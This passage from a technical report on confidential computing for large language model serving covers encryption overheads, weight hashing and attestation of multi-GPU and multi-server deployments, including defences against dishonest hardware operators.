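The extra time, calculated as before, explains why the two trends run in opposite directions. With split attention, it grows about fourfold as the prompt grows eightfold. Without the split, it stays between 15 and 37 milliseconds while the rest of the work takes longer, so it becomes a smaller share of the total. This is the paper's best evidence that traffic on the links adds overhead of its own.

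The two series differ in model, precision and number of GPUs as well as in the method of splitting, although Asad and Grunseid write that only the method differs. They also turned off some of SGLang's optimisations for these tests. With those optimisations on, and attention split over all eight GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7 showed no measurable loss at 32,000 tokens of prompt and 2,048 of answer. An extra 96 milliseconds per request would have caused a loss of about 5% there. The penalty for long prompts may therefore depend on the software settings as much as on the links.

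The advice to split a mixture-of-experts model's experts across GPUs, and to leave the attention layers whole where memory allows, is still sensible. However, the host may learn something about the text from the volume of traffic that expert parallelism produces.

### Training

Encryption slows training more than well-configured serving because the GPUs exchange large amounts of data at every training step. Asad and Grunseid trained two in-house models on the eight B200s. With encryption, a 41-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision took 15.8 seconds per step instead of 13.95, or 13% longer. A mixture-of-experts model of about 43 billion parameters took 11% longer. They summarise the slowdown as 10 to 13%, but the first model took 24% longer at 8-bit precision, so that range holds only for the configurations they recommend.

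Verma and Drean measured larger losses when fine-tuning existing models on eight GPUs:

| Model | GPUs | Training all the weights | Training a small add-on (LoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 B300s | 21.0% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 H200s | 18.0% | 32.3% |

LoRA updates only a small set of added weights, so each step contains less computation and the fixed delays take up a larger share of the time. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training slowdown to encrypted communication between GPUs. The H200 results make that doubtful as a general rule, because H200s don't encrypt their links and slowed down about as much as the B300s.

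### Loading the weights

The server copies the weights from CPU to GPU when it starts and again after every reset. Asad and Grunseid report that in one test in confidential mode, copies of 1 MB or more ran at 7 to 10 GB/s. Elsewhere they write that confidential mode cuts the rate from 51.6 to 3.5 GB/s, and they don't explain the difference. Pinned memory, which the operating system keeps in a fixed place, is normally faster to copy from than ordinary memory. In confidential mode, however, Verma and Drean measured 4 to 11 GB/s for pinned memory and 15 GB/s for ordinary memory, so the standard advice to use pinned memory doesn't apply.

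One CPU core does the encryption for each GPU, and adding threads doesn't help. But eight GPUs can load in parallel. Each would receive 125 GB of Kimi K2's 1 TB, which would take about 13 seconds at 10 GB/s or 36 seconds at 3.5 GB/s if the disks and the CPU can keep up.

Serving software may not come close to those speeds. Yin and Wang loaded a 59 GiB model onto one confidential B300 in 287 seconds with vLLM's default loader. Their own loader, which spreads the copies over several CUDA contexts, each with its own secure channels to the GPU, took 8.4 seconds. Their abstract describes this as a 34-fold slowdown in loading, but both runs used confidential mode, so the difference comes from the loaders and not the encryption. At the default loader's rate, eight GPUs loading in parallel would take about nine minutes to load Kimi K2.

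Confidential mode also takes a fixed 700 MB of memory on each B200, according to Asad and Grunseid. That comes to 5.6 GB on an eight-GPU server, or about 1% of the 460 GB that an 8-bit trillion-parameter model would leave for the key-value cache.

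## Tying the reports and the weights into one verdict: a one-trillion-parameter model on one server

Eight B200s can in principle load Kimi K2 in under a minute. A completed load doesn't show that the right weights arrived, and the GPUs' reports don't cover weights. To prove to a customer that the server runs the published model, someone has to hash the weights as they load, and the CPU's signature has to cover the hash.

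The table traces the 8-bit version of Kimi K2, about 1 TB, from the developer's files to the memory of eight GPUs in one confidential VM. The stages from the disk image to the disk read follow a design by Tinfoil (2026), the company where Verma and Drean work.

| Stage | What gets a hash | Who computes it | Signature that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Every file | The developer | The developer's, on the weight manifest |
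| Disk image | Every 4 KB block, then the hashes themselves, up to one root hash | Whoever builds the image | None, but anyone with the files can recompute the root |
| VM launch | The firmware, the kernel and the settings that contain the root | The CPU and the VM's boot software | The CPU's, on the quote |
| Reading from disk | Every block again | The kernel in the VM | The quote, which covers the kernel |
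| Slicing for eight GPUs | Nothing | Nobody | The quote, if it covers the serving program |
| Copy to each GPU | Nothing, though an authentication tag protects the encrypted data | The driver and the GPU, for the tag | None |
| GPU memory | Nothing | Nobody | None |

### From published files to one root hash

A weight manifest is a signed list of the hashes of all the weight files. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes the format that Sigstore, an open system for signing software, uses for such lists. An inner list gives each file's hash, a signature covers the list, and an outer layer adds the certificate that ties the signature to the developer. Anyone who changes a number in a file changes its hash and can't sign a new list in the developer's name.

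Tinfoil's tool, Modelwrap, packages models from Hugging Face, the site where many developers publish open weights. The user names a model and a commit, which identifies one exact version of its files. Modelwrap downloads the files, compares them with Hugging Face's checksums and arranges them in a fixed way, so that two people who package the same model get identical results. The checksum comparison would miss a change that an attacker made on Hugging Face before the user chose the commit. A developer's signature would catch it, and Gan and Ghodsi count a compromised hosting site among the attacks that signatures should stop.

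Modelwrap then packs the weights and configuration files into a read-only disk image and builds a hash tree over it, which lets the server check any small piece without reading the rest. The tool cuts the image into 4 KB blocks and hashes each one. A hash takes 32 bytes, so 128 hashes fill another 4 KB block, which the tool hashes in turn until one hash remains. For 1 TB, there are about 244 million blocks of data, followed by levels of 1.9 million, 14,902, 117 and finally one block of hashes. The hash of that last block is the root, and it depends on every bit of the image. All the hashes together take up

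$$\frac{1}{128} + \frac{1}{128^2} + \dots \approx 0.79\%$$

of the size of the data, or about 7.9 GB, which agrees with the 0.8% that Tinfoil measured. Tinfoil packaged a 554 GB version of Kimi K2, presumably at about 4 bits per parameter, in 13 minutes and 25 seconds. At that rate the 8-bit version would take about 24 minutes, but someone has to do this only once, and not on the server itself.

### Getting the root under the CPU's signature

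The CPU measures a confidential VM as it starts, before the VM reads the weights from disk. Tinfoil's documentation says this is why the weights need their own hash commitment. Tinfoil puts the root hash on the kernel command line, which holds settings that the Linux kernel receives at boot. The boot measurements include that line, so the quote covers the root hash before the VM reads any weights.

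The kernel also has to enforce the root, which it does with dm-verity, a component that Android phones have used since 2013 to check their system software. When the serving program reads a block, dm-verity hashes it, follows the tree up to the root and compares the result with the value on the command line. If they match, the program gets the data. Otherwise it gets a read error. Since the quote also covers the kernel, a customer can conclude that the VM can't load weights from that disk unless they match the root.

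The customer must also know which values to expect. According to Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture*, the hardware report covers the firmware, the kernel and the small file system used during boot. The paper also says that the expected values for the weights come from a signed Sigstore record. For an open model, the customer can instead run Modelwrap on the same commit and compare the roots.

A server can instead hash the weights after it has started. In *Attestable Audit*, the measured server program can put the digest in the quote's free data field, in a register that software can only extend, or in a kernel log. In the design of *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the server hashes the weights once at start-up and includes the digest in every later attestation. The digest also covers an adapter, a small set of added weights, which is sensible because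 an adapter can greatly change a model's behaviour.

Hashing at run time lets the server switch models without a restart, while changing the root on the command line requires a restart and produces a different quote. Run-time hashing is easier to get wrong, because the server must hash the same copy in private memory that it later sends to the GPUs. If it hashes the data on disk and then reads the disk again, the host can change the data between the two reads. Tinfoil raises the same objection to checking a developer's signature once after the download.

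If the weights are secret, a customer can't compute the expected hash. Tinfoil notes that customers can still see whether the hash stays the same, so a provider couldn't quietly replace the model. *Attestable Audit* describes an auditing program that runs in a confidential VM with a GPU, benchmarks the secret weights, and certifies the scores for that hash. One benchmark might measure how well the model resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.

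### Reading, slicing and copying a terabyte

Asad and Grunseid found that disk traffic uses the kernel's own bounce buffer, so data from the disk first arrives in shared memory that the host can see. The VM then copies each block into private memory, where dm-verity checks it, so the host can't alter a block after the check.

Verification made Tinfoil's test reads from fast disks take about 80% longer, and for Kimi K2 the verified reads would probably take longer than the encryption. Loading all eight GPUs in about 13 seconds, at 10 GB/s each, would require the disks and the kernel to supply 80 GB/s. If the disks deliver 20 GB/s, reading 1 TB takes 50 seconds without verification and about 90 seconds with it. The percentage slowdown would be greater with faster disks, because hashing a block takes the same CPU time whatever the disk. Tinfoil expects optimisations in Linux 6.19 to speed up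 these reads by roughly 35%. Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity has no further effect on speed.

The serving program then cuts the tensors into slices. Suppose a file stores a matrix row by row, with 2,048 one-byte numbers in each row, and the program gives each GPU an eighth of every row. Each GPU then gets 256 of every 2,048 bytes, so every 4 KB disk block contains 512 bytes for each of the eight GPUs. No GPU receives a whole block, so none could check its data against the hash tree.

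The customer relies on the serving program to cut the slices correctly. The quote has to cover the program's settings as well as its code, because some serving programs can lower the precision of weights while loading them. A server could then read exactly the published files and still run a worse model. Tinfoil built Modelwrap partly because customers suspect providers of quietly serving such models.

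Slices of this kind have to be gathered into large buffers before they are copied to the GPU. Small copies are slow because every copy has a fixed set-up time. Asad and Grunseid measured 9.64 GB/s for 64 MB copies and 0.13 GB/s for 4 KB copies. At the lower rate, loading one GPU's 125 GB would take about 16 minutes. Using 16 threads on one GPU cut the rate for large copies from 10.2 to 5.4 GB/s.

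The GPU can use the authentication tag on each copy to check that the data came from the VM. A remote customer can't use the tag as evidence, because the driver and the GPU share the key and either could have made the tag.

### Hashing the slices on the GPUs

The hashes check the weights only as far as the VM's memory, so the claim that the eight GPUs hold Kimi K2 depends on measured software in the VM having loaded it correctly. Each GPU could hash its own slice of the weights as a further check.

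GPUs are fast enough for this. Gan and Ghodsi's system hashes a model directly in GPU memory, whole or layer by layer, up to 269 times as fast as their CPU baseline. Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs, in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), estimate that a CPU needs several minutes to hash 100 GB. They want the GPU to hash the weights where it will use them, so an attacker can't switch the data between the check and the use. They also promise to take less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which looks optimistic because it would mean hashing more than 1 TB a second, about the memory speed they quote for GPUs.

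A verifier would need reference hashes, but a slice matches no published file. Its contents depend on the number of GPUs, how the program splits the model, and the program's version. The owner of the weights would have to load the correct model in the same configuration, record eight hashes, and repeat this after every change.

A lattice hash, one of the types that Gan and Ghodsi implement, might avoid this work. It turns each piece of data $M_i$ into a vector of numbers $h(M_i)$ and adds the vectors:

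$$\mathrm{LtHash}(M_1,\dots,M_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} h(M_i) \bmod q$$

The order of the additions doesn't matter, so the hashes of two separate sets of pieces add up to the hash of both sets together. Eight GPUs could each hash their own slice, and a verifier could add the eight results and compare the total with one published value. The same value would work for any number of GPUs. The pieces would have to be small enough that no slice splits one. Each piece would have to be hashed together with its position in the model, as Gan and Ghodsi already require for security. Tensors that several GPUs hold in full should count only once.

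But no GPU would sign the result. Software in the VM starts the hashing program and reads its output, so dishonest software could report any value, and the customer would again depend on the CPU's quote. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the user's machine is honest. Spoczynski and Melara say their method will gain hardware attestation only with TDX Connect. Hashing on the GPU would still catch a faulty loader or a corrupted copy, and the server could repeat it every day without reading the disk. To free the customer from relying on the VM, NVIDIA would have to let the GPU's firmware hash the weights and add the result to the signed report.

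### Giving the key only to an attested server

The owner of secret weights worries instead that they could end up readable on the wrong machine. Key release addresses this, and NVIDIA recommends running it through a key broker, a server that holds the keys and applies the owner's conditions for releasing them.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026), written with contributions from Intel engineers, describes such a system at Manifold Labs, which rents out computers owned by anonymous providers. For every VM, Manifold Labs encrypts the disk with a new random key, calculates the expected boot measurements, and stores both the key and the measurements with the key broker. The provider downloads the encrypted VM and starts it. A small program that runs early in boot obtains a quote, Intel's service checks the signature,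 and the broker compares the measurements with the stored ones. If they match, the broker releases the key in a form that only that program can use. If the provider has changed the firmware or the kernel, the measurements won't match and the disk stays encrypted.

In this design, the early check uses only the CPU's quote. Manifold Labs checks the GPUs later, before it gives the server any work. That order is safe if the disk contains only an operating system, but an owner who stored weights on it would want the broker to verify the GPU reports first.

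A server must satisfy the key broker before it can decrypt its disk. This protects the model's owner, but it doesn't tell a customer which model the disk contains. Standard Linux disk encryption also doesn't detect tampering by itself. An attacker could restore an older version of the encrypted disk or corrupt blocks, though without controlling what they decrypt to. Tinfoil therefore offers encryption in addition to the hash tree for customers with private weights. The hash tree fixes which model runs, and the encryption limits where it can run.

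### One verdict from nine signed items

Composite attestation means combining a B200 server's eight GPU reports and its CPU quote into one verdict on the server as a whole.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published a general architecture for attestation, RFC 9334, in January 2023. Besides the verifier, it defines an attester, which produces the evidence, and a relying party, which acts on the verifier's result. A machine with several attesting parts is a composite device. One part, the lead attester, collects evidence from the others and passes it on. Here the VM is the lead attester, the GPUs are the other parts, and the relying party might be a key broker or a hospital's software.

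A lead attester can forward the other parts' evidence unchanged, or check it and pass on its own findings. NVIDIA's verifier checks the evidence and passes on its findings in local mode. Forwarding is safer for a remote customer, who can then check the GPUs' signatures without relying on the VM's check.

The newer IETF drafts specify what the combined evidence should contain, but for different readers. *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) is written for the tenant. Its token contains the verifier's nonce and one entry per device, with the device's measurements, its certificates and, optionally, the TDISP interface report that describes the device's locked configuration. The signature fields for each device cover its measurements or its answer to a challenge, but not the interface report, so a remote verifier who relies on that report must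 trust whoever signed the token as a whole. The draft also allows entries for older devices that can't attest, identified by little more than their manufacturer and model numbers, which a verifier has to treat as unproven.

Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad (2026), of Microsoft and NVIDIA, write for the operator in *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation*. They point out that checking a whole server currently takes a separate exchange with every device, after which the verifier has to reconstruct how the parts fit together. In their draft, a lead attester such as the server's own security chip signs one token containing a 32-byte nonce, the lead attester's measurements and a hash of each device's evidence. The evidence travels alongside the token, unaltered and with the device's own signature.

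The software that gathers this evidence can be dishonest. A verifier can catch a changed report by its hash and an old one by its nonce, but the software can still supply a valid report from the wrong GPU under the label "GPU 3". Sun and colleagues state that a verifier can detect this only with a trusted list of which device belongs in which position. A cloud company that checks its own machines can easily keep such a list. The draft leaves TDISP and attestation by tenants out of scope, so a hospital that distrusts the cloud company would need a list from someone else.

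Richardson (2025) stated this division of labour most clearly in an earlier draft, which proposed one verifier for the evidence from each component and another for "the arrangement and relationships between Components". Neither Intel nor NVIDIA offers the second service to a remote customer for a server like this one, though for Hopper, NVIDIA's program in the VM does a version of it with the topology check. Richardson's draft won't become a standard, because *Taxonomy of Composite Attesters* (Richardson, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) replaced the text with a notice that it had moved to the working group's wiki. Another IETF draft, *RATS Many-Verifiers* (2026), covers machines whose parts need several verifiers, as this server needs Intel's and NVIDIA's.

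The verdict depends most on the CPU's quote, because only the quote covers the software that loaded the weights and collected the GPU reports. An attacker who can forge a quote can also fake the claims about the weights and the attached GPUs, even if all eight GPU reports are genuine. Researchers have undermined CPU attestation by physical means, and the design in *TEE Anchor* (2026) is meant to reduce this threat.

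### Showing that the GPUs are attached to this VM

Suppose one of the eight GPUs has old firmware with a known flaw. In a substitution attack, the operator answers the verifier's request with seven GPU reports from the server and an eighth from an up-to-date GPU in another rack. All nine signatures are valid, and the nonce is correct because a GPU signs whatever nonce it receives. In a relay attack, the operator forwards the verifier's request to a different machine, which returns an accurate report about itself. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes this as presenting valid evidence from another execution environment as evidence about the intended one.

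To prevent both, measured software in the VM should collect the reports through the NVIDIA driver, which has an SPDM session with each GPU. Only the two ends of a session know its keys. If the driver requires each report to come from the same GPU that opened the session, the GPU with the old firmware can't pass off another GPU's report as its own. The operator could still forward the entire session to the GPU in the other rack, but that GPU is genuine and up to date, and it would hold the keys, so the operator couldn't read the traffic in between. The model would run farther from the CPU, but the connection would be just as secure.

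The software can then put a hash of all eight reports in the quote's free data field, which holds only 64 bytes. The CPU's signature therefore covers the reports, and the customer can infer from the measured code that the reports describe the GPUs attached to the VM.

An open session doesn't show that a GPU has passed its checks. Asad and Grunseid write that the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds, but Gu and colleagues found that an H100 and its driver derive the keys before then, at start-up. The VM therefore has to withhold the weights until the reports pass. With TDISP, the CPU's trusted component would compare the identities and keep an unaccepted GPU away from private memory, so less would depend on the driver.

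Some designs compute the GPU's nonce from the customer's nonce and the VM's public key, which stops an operator from reusing a report for a different VM. This doesn't prevent a relay, because any GPU would sign the computed value just as it would sign a random one.

| What a dishonest operator might try | What prevents it | What the customer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Replay an old report | The nonce | The verifier, to require the nonce in all nine items |
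| Connect the customer to a different VM | The hash of the VM's public key in the quote | The CPU's signature |
| Supply another GPU's report | A match between the GPU that opened the session and the one that signed | The driver in the VM or, with TDISP, the CPU's trusted component |
| Add another GPU to the NVLink group | The keys for the NVLink connections | An exchange of keys that NVIDIA hasn't documented |

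*PRA-TLS* includes a test of whether two programs in TEEs are on the same machine. The program that produces the evidence encrypts the nonce with a key that depends on the machine's hardware, and the program that received the request tries to decrypt it. If the programs are on different machines, their keys differ and decryption fails. A CPU and a GPU share no such built-in secret, so the SPDM session has to serve the same purpose.

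None of this shows where the server is, because a VM's attestation covers what code runs but not where it runs. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap by tying the quote to evidence from a Trusted Platform Module, a security component whose keys the cloud provider vouches for. Both must then come from the same physical machine. This helps a customer who trusts a particular cloud company's buildings but worries that someone has moved the VM elsewhere. It is less useful to a customer who distrusts the cloud company itself, because that company is one of the design's two sources of trust.

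NVIDIA regards the general problem as unsolved. In the abstract of a June 2026 talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026), both of NVIDIA, listed "binding discrete components into trusted subsystems to prevent relay and substitution attacks" among the challenges they had encountered. They discussed it as a matter of standards and consistency across manufacturers, so they weren't admitting that eight GPUs on one NVIDIA board are open to such attacks. But the draft by Sun and colleagues, with a co-author from NVIDIA, appeared in September and still doesn't prevent a relay on the bus inside a server, leaving that to additional hardware-specific protection.

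### What existing systems tie together

*EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond the VM and attests the application inside it. It does so because an administrator of Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many servers, can open a command line inside a confidential VM as its most privileged user. This would expose any keys that the VM as a whole had received.

EnclaveX therefore gives the keys to the application. The owner first attests a key-holding service that runs in its own TEE, then sends it a policy. When the VM starts, a module in its kernel asks the driver to attest the GPU and sends the reports for both the VM and the GPU to the service. If the reports satisfy the policy, the service issues the module a signing key and marks the VM and GPU as attested. The module then hashes the running application and signs the hash, and the service releases the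 decryption keys if the hash is on the owner's list. The VM's measurements cover the kernel module. EnclaveX also turns off the kernel's memory-dumping features so that an administrator can't copy the keys out of memory.

The result joins the VM, the GPU and the application, but no step in the workflow hashes the weights. The owner knows that only an approved program can decrypt them, while a user of the service learns nothing about which model is running. Schambach and colleagues tested the system with one H200 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so they didn't need to show that several GPUs belong together. EnclaveX ran no measurably slower than an ordinary confidential VM with a confidential GPU.

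Other systems combine CPU and GPU evidence in simpler ways. In *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential Kubernetes clusters, each server's combined report includes the GPU's evidence, and one service checks it together with the CPU's measurements. Cohere, which develops language models, uses composite attestation in a hosted service to check whether the hardware is genuine, whether its configuration is secure and whether it runs the expected code. The code check covers the inference software, but it would extend to the weights only if that software verifies them.

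Manifold Labs places NVIDIA's attestation result in the data field of the CPU's quote, as a server with eight GPUs requires. A validator sends each VM a new nonce about every 72 minutes, and the VM must return a quote that contains it. Patidar and colleagues write that the GPU report confirms active memory encryption, but NVIDIA's GPUs don't encrypt their memory. They also start all GPUs in Protected PCIe mode, which exists only for Hopper, yet list the B200 as supported hardware.

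To stop a provider from copying a VM to another machine, the key broker records the IP address from which the VM first attested and rejects later requests from any other address. If a provider's address changes for an innocent reason, the provider permanently loses access to the VM. A dishonest provider could still run the VM on a different machine by routing its traffic through the recorded address.

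## A model spread over several servers

At 16 bits per parameter, a one-trillion-parameter model takes up 2 TB and needs two B200 servers, leaving about 930 GB for the key-value cache. A confidential VM can't span both servers, because the keys that protect its memory exist only inside one machine. The model therefore runs in two VMs, each with its own CPU quote and eight GPU reports.

Engineers would probably split Kimi K2 as a pipeline, with layers 1 to 31 on the first server, layers 32 to 61 on the second, and tensor parallelism inside each. For every token, the first server sends one vector of about 14 KB over the network to the second, which finishes the computation and sends back the chosen token.

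### What the first server's evidence leaves open

Suppose a hospital checks all nine signed items from the first server and sends it a patient's record. The measured software computes 31 layers and sends the activations to whatever address it has for the second server. The operator runs the network and could put an ordinary computer at that address. That computer would receive data derived from the record and write the answer in plain text, and the first server's quote would look the same.

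Both servers could pass attestation while the first one sends its activations to a third machine. To prevent this, the two VMs have to check each other, and the encrypted channel between them has to end inside the VMs that produced the evidence. Someone also has to keep a list of the members and the slice of the model each one serves.

The group doesn't have to include every machine in the service. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for confidential model serving, divides a typical service into a client, a gateway that reads each request's metadata and picks a server, and inference nodes that process the user's data unencrypted. The gateway can stay outside the group if the client encrypts the prompt so that only the inference nodes can read it.

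### Attested channels

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic, lets a server prove that it holds the private key for its certificate. This shows who controls a name, but not what software is running. Attested TLS ties the key to a quote, and each VM does the following for the other:

1. When the VM starts, its measured software generates a key pair and keeps the private key in the VM's private memory.
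2. The other VM sends a nonce $n$. The software collects a report containing $n$ from each GPU and requests a CPU quote with this value in its free data field:

$$D = H(n \,\|\, pk \,\|\, r_1 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, r_8 \,\|\, s)$$

3. The other VM checks the quote and the GPU reports and recomputes $D$. It completes the connection only if its partner proves that it holds the private key for $pk$.

Here $pk$ is the public key, $r_1$ to $r_8$ are the GPU reports, and $s$ describes the slice of the model. With SHA-512 as the hash function $H$, the output exactly fills the 64-byte field. An operator who copies a genuine VM's evidence to another machine can't complete the connection without the private key.

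*Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* also uses the quote's data field. Kubernetes schedules programs in units called pods, and each pod's specification lists its programs and settings. The system puts hashes of these specifications in that field, and the CPU signs them on every request. If a specification also named the layers that a server loads, the signature would cover that assignment too.

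Two VMs that check each other can't both have the other's hash built into their images as a reference value, because updating the hash in one image changes that image's own hash, which then has to be updated in the other. If both VMs start from identical images with identical settings, each can compare the other's measurements with its own. Otherwise, the model's owner can sign a list of accepted measurements and build the key for checking that signature into every image. The owner can then change the list without changing any image.

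### Who belongs to the group, and which layers each member holds

Two VMs can each pass attestation and still be wrongly paired. An operator might run the current version of a model on one group of servers and an older version on another, then connect the servers holding the first half of the current version to those holding the second half of the older one. Every machine would be running approved software on genuine weights, but together they would serve a model that nobody released.

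The member list should therefore give the public key, the root hash of the weights and the range of layers for each position. If both servers use the same 2 TB disk image, the root hash doesn't show which half a server loaded, so the value $D$ should include the slice.

Serving programs that run on several machines commonly get their position in the group and the first server's address from Kubernetes settings. NVIDIA warns in its documentation for confidential containers that these environment variables and configuration files can be manipulated unless the owner delivers them as sealed secrets, which only an attested VM can open. Attested channels limit the damage from a false address, because the connection fails when the machine at that address can't produce the right evidence. The channels don't help if two genuine members receive false positions, so the positions have to come from the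 signed list.

### Checking every pair, or trusting a coordinator

In the simplest design, each of the $n$ servers checks the other $n-1$, for a total of $n(n-1)$ checks. The alternative is a coordinator, a small program in its own confidential VM that checks each server and admits it to the group. Each server also checks the coordinator, for a total of $2n$ checks. Checking a B200 server involves nine signed items, while a coordinator without a GPU has only its quote.

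| Servers | Checks, every pair | Signed items to verify | Checks, coordinator | Signed items to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 18 | 4 | 20 |
| 8 | 56 | 504 | 16 | 80 |
| 32 | 992 | 8,928 | 64 | 320 |

For two servers, the direct method takes slightly less work and needs no extra VM. For 32 servers, computers can still verify the 8,928 signatures quickly, but the load on outside services is a bigger problem. If every server relied on NVIDIA's remote service, that service would evaluate 7,936 GPU reports, compared with 256 with a coordinator.

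A pipeline needs fewer checks because each server exchanges data only with its neighbours. The customer then relies on the first server to verify the second, the second to verify the third, and so on. With expert parallelism, every server must check every other, since any server may need experts on any other. The 128 GPUs on which LMSYS ran Kimi K2 would fill 16 servers, each checking the other 15, for a total of 240 checks.

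The designs also differ in what the customer learns. Without a coordinator, a hospital can attest one server and infer from its measured code that the server refuses unattested partners, but the hospital learns little about which servers those partners are. A coordinator can put a hash of the member list in its own quote, so the hospital can check the membership of the whole group at once. The coordinator then gives each admitted server a certificate, and the servers accept only partners with a certificate for the current list.

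The key-holding service in EnclaveX is close to such a coordinator. Schambach and colleagues add each new VM's ID to the service's policy and claim that marking a VM as attested gives it the "singleton property", presumably meaning that an operator can't start a second copy under the same identity. In a split model, that would keep two machines from both claiming layers 32 to 61. But the service was built to admit VMs one at a time, and their single-GPU test didn't show it managing a group.

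A coordinator concentrates risk, since anyone who breaks into it can admit any machine. But it needs no GPU driver or serving software and never has to handle prompts, so it has much less code to audit.

### When a server restarts

A VM that restarts loses its private key, so the rest of the group must treat it as a new member, even if it runs on the same hardware. Rejoining a group of $n$ VMs takes $2(n-1)$ new checks without a coordinator, or 62 when $n = 32$, but only two with a coordinator.

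Suppose an operator replaces a server because its GPU firmware has a known flaw. Removing the old server from the cluster is harder than admitting the new one, because the old VM may still be running, and any member that hasn't received the updated member list will keep sending it activations. To limit this, a coordinator can number each version of the list and issue short-lived certificates. If the members share a key for decrypting prompts, the coordinator also has to replace that key, because the removed VM still has it.

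The coordinator can restart too. It can save the member list on disk, but the disk belongs to the operator, who could supply an older copy that still includes the removed server. Encrypting the list doesn't prevent this. The owner of the model could approve every restart of the coordinator, or several coordinators could keep copies and compare version numbers. Three coordinators would need six checks among themselves. Extra copies also help with outages. Confidential computing doesn't guarantee protection against outages, so NVIDIA recommends replication.

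Restarting either server of a two-server pipeline interrupts every conversation, because each server keeps the key-value cache only for its own layers. The new VM first has to load its 1 TB share of the weights, which would take about 90 seconds with the disk speed and verification slowdown estimated earlier. If the second server restarted, the first then has to process every open conversation again from the beginning, because it doesn't store the activations it sent earlier.

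Updating the GPU driver changes the measurements. The operator needs a second pair of servers to keep the service running while the first pair restarts, and the owner's policy has to accept both versions during the update. If the old version has a security flaw, the owner should set a date after which the policy rejects it, because otherwise the operator could leave the update unfinished indefinitely.

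### Why the network card can't read GPU memory

Ordinary GPU clusters send data between servers using remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets network cards read and write memory on other machines with little CPU work. Early systems first copied data from the GPU to the CPU's memory. *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference* (2026) counts six hops on that route. NVIDIA's GPUDirect RDMA shortens it by letting the network card read and write GPU memory directly over PCIe.

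CC mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, as Asad and Grunseid reported in June 2026 for their B200 server. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes had already listed the feature as "incompatible with CC", both for single GPUs and for Protected PCIe mode. The same notes separately list features that a future release might enable, and GPUDirect RDMA isn't among them.

The reason is plain enough. An ordinary network card answers to the host, and a card that could read a GPU's protected memory could copy the weights out of it. Asad and Grunseid describe the replacement route as GPU to CPU to CPU to GPU. Given how bounce buffers work, and if the two VMs encrypt what they send each other, the route would look like this:

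1. The first GPU encrypts the data and puts it in shared memory.
2. The first VM decrypts the data, encrypts it again for the other VM, and puts it back in shared memory.
3. The network cards carry it to shared memory on the second server.
4. The second VM decrypts the data and encrypts it again for its GPU.
5. The second GPU fetches the data and decrypts it.

The data is therefore encrypted or decrypted six times, four of them on the CPUs. If the two GPUs shared a key, the CPUs could pass the encrypted data along without decrypting it, but NVIDIA has not documented a way for GPUs in different VMs to agree on a key.

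The slowdown depends on how the engineers split the model. In a pipeline, 32 conversations send about 460 KB between the servers at each decode step. At the speeds Asad and Grunseid measured for copies of about that size, each copy between CPU and GPU would take less than 0.1 milliseconds. Tensor parallelism across the two servers would be far slower, because even a 4 KB copy took about 31 microseconds in their tests. Each of Kimi K2's 122 all-reduces per step would need one copy out of a GPU and one into another, which adds about 7.5 milliseconds per step, not counting network time. That is longer than the whole decode step in their test of a 9-billion-parameter model.

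Asad and Grunseid expect TDISP to remove the detour eventually, if a platform supports it for both the GPU and the network card. They note that the hardware and driver support has not yet shipped on the kind of system they tested. The network card would then become a trusted device, with its own firmware to check. A server with eight GPUs and one card per GPU would have eight more devices to attest, and the data would still need encryption between servers.

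NVIDIA's container software also doesn't support direct transfers between PCIe devices, because a component of the Linux stack can't yet map the devices' memory regions. GPUDirect RDMA needs these transfers, so lifting the restriction in the GPU driver wouldn't be enough to make it work with that software.

### Separate servers for reading prompts and writing answers

Large services often run prefill, which reads the prompt, and decoding, which writes the answer, on different GPUs. In this arrangement, called prefill/decode disaggregation, the prefill GPUs send the key-value cache to the decoding GPUs. *Callo* (2026) gives two reasons for separating the phases. When both share a GPU, a long prefill delays other users' answers. The phases also need different resources, since prefill depends mainly on computing power and decoding on memory bandwidth.

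Both sets need the whole model, so a 2 TB model would occupy at least four B200 servers. The cache reflects the content of the conversation, so it needs the same protection in transit as the prompt.

The transfer can limit performance even without encryption. *SmartGen* (2026) describes prefill and decode clusters connected by RDMA network cards whose limited bandwidth can easily hold up the whole system. *RAPID-Serve* (2026) measured the transfer inside a single server with eight AMD GPUs, four for each phase, and found an average overhead of 1.4 times for throughput and 1.9 times for the time to the first token. The overhead was larger for short prompts because they leave less computation to overlap with the transfer. The serving program, vLLM, computes the first token again on the decode side, so the user's wait for that token includes the transfer.

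In CC mode, the transfer would have to take the longer route. Kimi K2 compresses its cache to 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers, or about 70 KB per token at 16 bits. A prompt of 32,000 tokens therefore produces about 2.2 GB, which a 400-gigabit network card could send in about 45 milliseconds. At the 10 GB/s of the encrypted path between CPU and GPU, one GPU would need about 220 milliseconds to pass the cache to its VM, and the receiving GPU would need about another 220 milliseconds to load it. Software can overlap the stages and divide the cache among several GPUs, but the encrypted path would still be slower than the network card. Encrypting the data for the network would add more work.

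These are estimates because nobody appears to have published a measurement. Asad and Grunseid call the missing test "a gap rather than a quantified cost". Their low figures for confidential serving, about 3% on eight GPUs, therefore don't apply to a service that runs the two phases on separate servers.

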